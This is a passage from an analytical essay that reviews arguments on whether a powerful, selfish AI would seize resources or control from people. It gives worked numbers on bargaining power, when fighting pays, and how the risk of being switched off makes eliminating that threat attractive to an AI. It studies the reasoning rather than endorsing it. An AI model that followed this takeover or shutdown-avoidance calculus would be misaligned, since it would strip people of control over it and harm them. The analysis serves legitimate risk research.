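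At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 tonnes and seizing everything is worth 190, but at 0.5 seizing everything is worth more, at 110 tonnes compared with 80. The same calculation applies when the AI has rivals, except that people move away instead of producing less. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it could live indefinitely through backups. He warns that developers who give a powerful AI short-term goals to make it safer might make it more destructive.

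Thompson concludes that people suffer the worst outcome only if the AI is impatient and they can neither punish it nor move to a rival. This usefully corrects the idea that a powerful, selfish AI would necessarily destroy everything people have. But it doesn't show that the AI wouldn't take control. An AI that taxes a trapped population already rules it, and Thompson accepts that the same reasoning would apply to a slave-owner. His final case also requires that people be free to stop working, because an AI that could punish them for refusing wouldn't have to pay in advance.

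More seriously, all four cases assume that people produce something the AI needs. Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI only briefly, and suggests that people might pay it to do less damage. But people would probably have nothing to offer an AI that could make or take everything it needed.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what happens as AI stops needing people's help. Suppose people need 10% of the world's resources to do their work and live as well as they did before AI. An AI that cared nothing for them would gain by leaving them that 10% only if their help added more to its output than it could produce with those resources itself. Once it no longer needed any help, people would have to be able to destroy more than 10% of its potential output to be left the same share. The same amount of damage would also matter less as the AI's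 output grew. Destroying 1 unit of output is a 20% loss for an AI that produces 5 units, but only a 1% loss for an AI that produces 100.

Mohseni assumes without proving that people's bargaining power will shrink in this way. It might not if, for example, new kinds of human work keep appearing. But premise 2 describes an AI that can do its work with little or no human labour, so anyone who fully accepts that premise can't also rely on the AI needing people.

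Whether an AI would gain by fighting people depends on both the value of trading with them and its chance of winning. Suppose the AI's own property contributes 40 points to its goal, and trade with people adds more. If it fights, it gets 90 points for winning, after allowing for war damage and the loss of everything people produced, and nothing for losing.

| Points from trade with people | Total points from peace | Chance of victory above which fighting pays |
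|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | Fighting never pays |
| 30 | 70 | 78% |
| 10 | 50 | 56% |
| 0 | 40 | 44% |

With a 60% chance of victory, the AI would keep the peace if trade was worth 30 points but fight if trade was worth only 10. If its own lawful property contributed 80 points, it would need an 89% chance of victory to gain from fighting, even if people produced nothing it could use. This supports a view that Mohseni attributes to Barnett, that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. But premises 4 and 5 describe an AI that is very likely to win, and at 95% it would fight for the extra points. Such an AI would keep the peace only if it had little use for more resources or cared about people.

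The table leaves out the risk that people will switch a peaceful AI off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much this risk matters. Suppose an AI gains one point in every period that it runs, and values each period 1% less than the one before. If people have a 1% chance of switching it off in each period, cooperating is worth about 50 points to it, while removing the threat is worth 99. Saklakov assumes that an attempt to remove the threat always succeeds. If failure would instead leave the AI with nothing, the attempt would need about a 51% chance of success to be the better choice, ignoring other drawbacks. If people had only a 0.1% chance of switching it off in each period, the attempt would need about a 92% chance.

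People could therefore make peace more attractive by promising not to switch the AI off, but they would give up one of their main protections. The AI's promises might be no more reliable than theirs. Mohseni notes that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger, so the weaker party may prefer to act early. Rendall and colleagues add that both sides might then have a reason to strike first, even if they would rather cooperate.

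The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Mohseni describes, thinks people could keep their property and live on the income from it if humans and AI systems all accepted the same law. Many AI systems might support such a law because each needed protection from the others, so the proposal depends on a balance of power among them. But the AI systems could also agree to respect one another's property without protecting people's.

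### Is the ability alone a reason for concern?

Karnofsky thinks an AI that could take control would have a reason to, because so few things could end civilisation if they tried. Armies are a good test of this reasoning. Most could overthrow their governments, but very few try in any given year, so the ability is poor evidence that a coup is coming. Sensible governments still take care over who commands the troops, because a coup would be disastrous and the plotters would hide their plans.

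Karnofsky's inference therefore justifies precautions if the chance of a motive isn't negligible, and nobody has shown that the chance is negligible. Governments also have long experience of what soldiers want and how to punish them, while developers have far less experience with the goals of advanced AI. But the inference doesn't establish how much people should give up for safety. A 1% chance that a powerful AI would seek control might justify strict inspections, while a 50% chance might justify not building it.

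His prediction of disaster also assumes that the AI has aims its developers didn't intend, and that companies race ahead using trial-and-error training without specific countermeasures. He chose these assumptions as a starting point, so the prediction describes what could happen if developers did nothing about the problem.

### What if people give the orders?

An AI wouldn't need a motive of its own if the people controlling it wanted power. Bales mentions that a group might use AI systems to disempower everybody else. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and think that states which don't put power first will probably lose influence to those that do. A human motive is much easier to argue for than one originating in the AI, because many people in history have wanted to rule others.

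Mohseni's reasoning about bargaining power also applies to these owners. If they no longer needed other people's labour and had no reason to fear a revolt, trade would give them little reason to share what the AI produced. They might still share it because, as humans, they might care about other people.

If the AI's owners used it to take control, a few people would be overpowering the rest, not an AI overpowering humanity. But the owners would have put the AI in charge of the armies and factories, so if it turned out to have goals of its own, it would already have most of what it needed to take control from them too.
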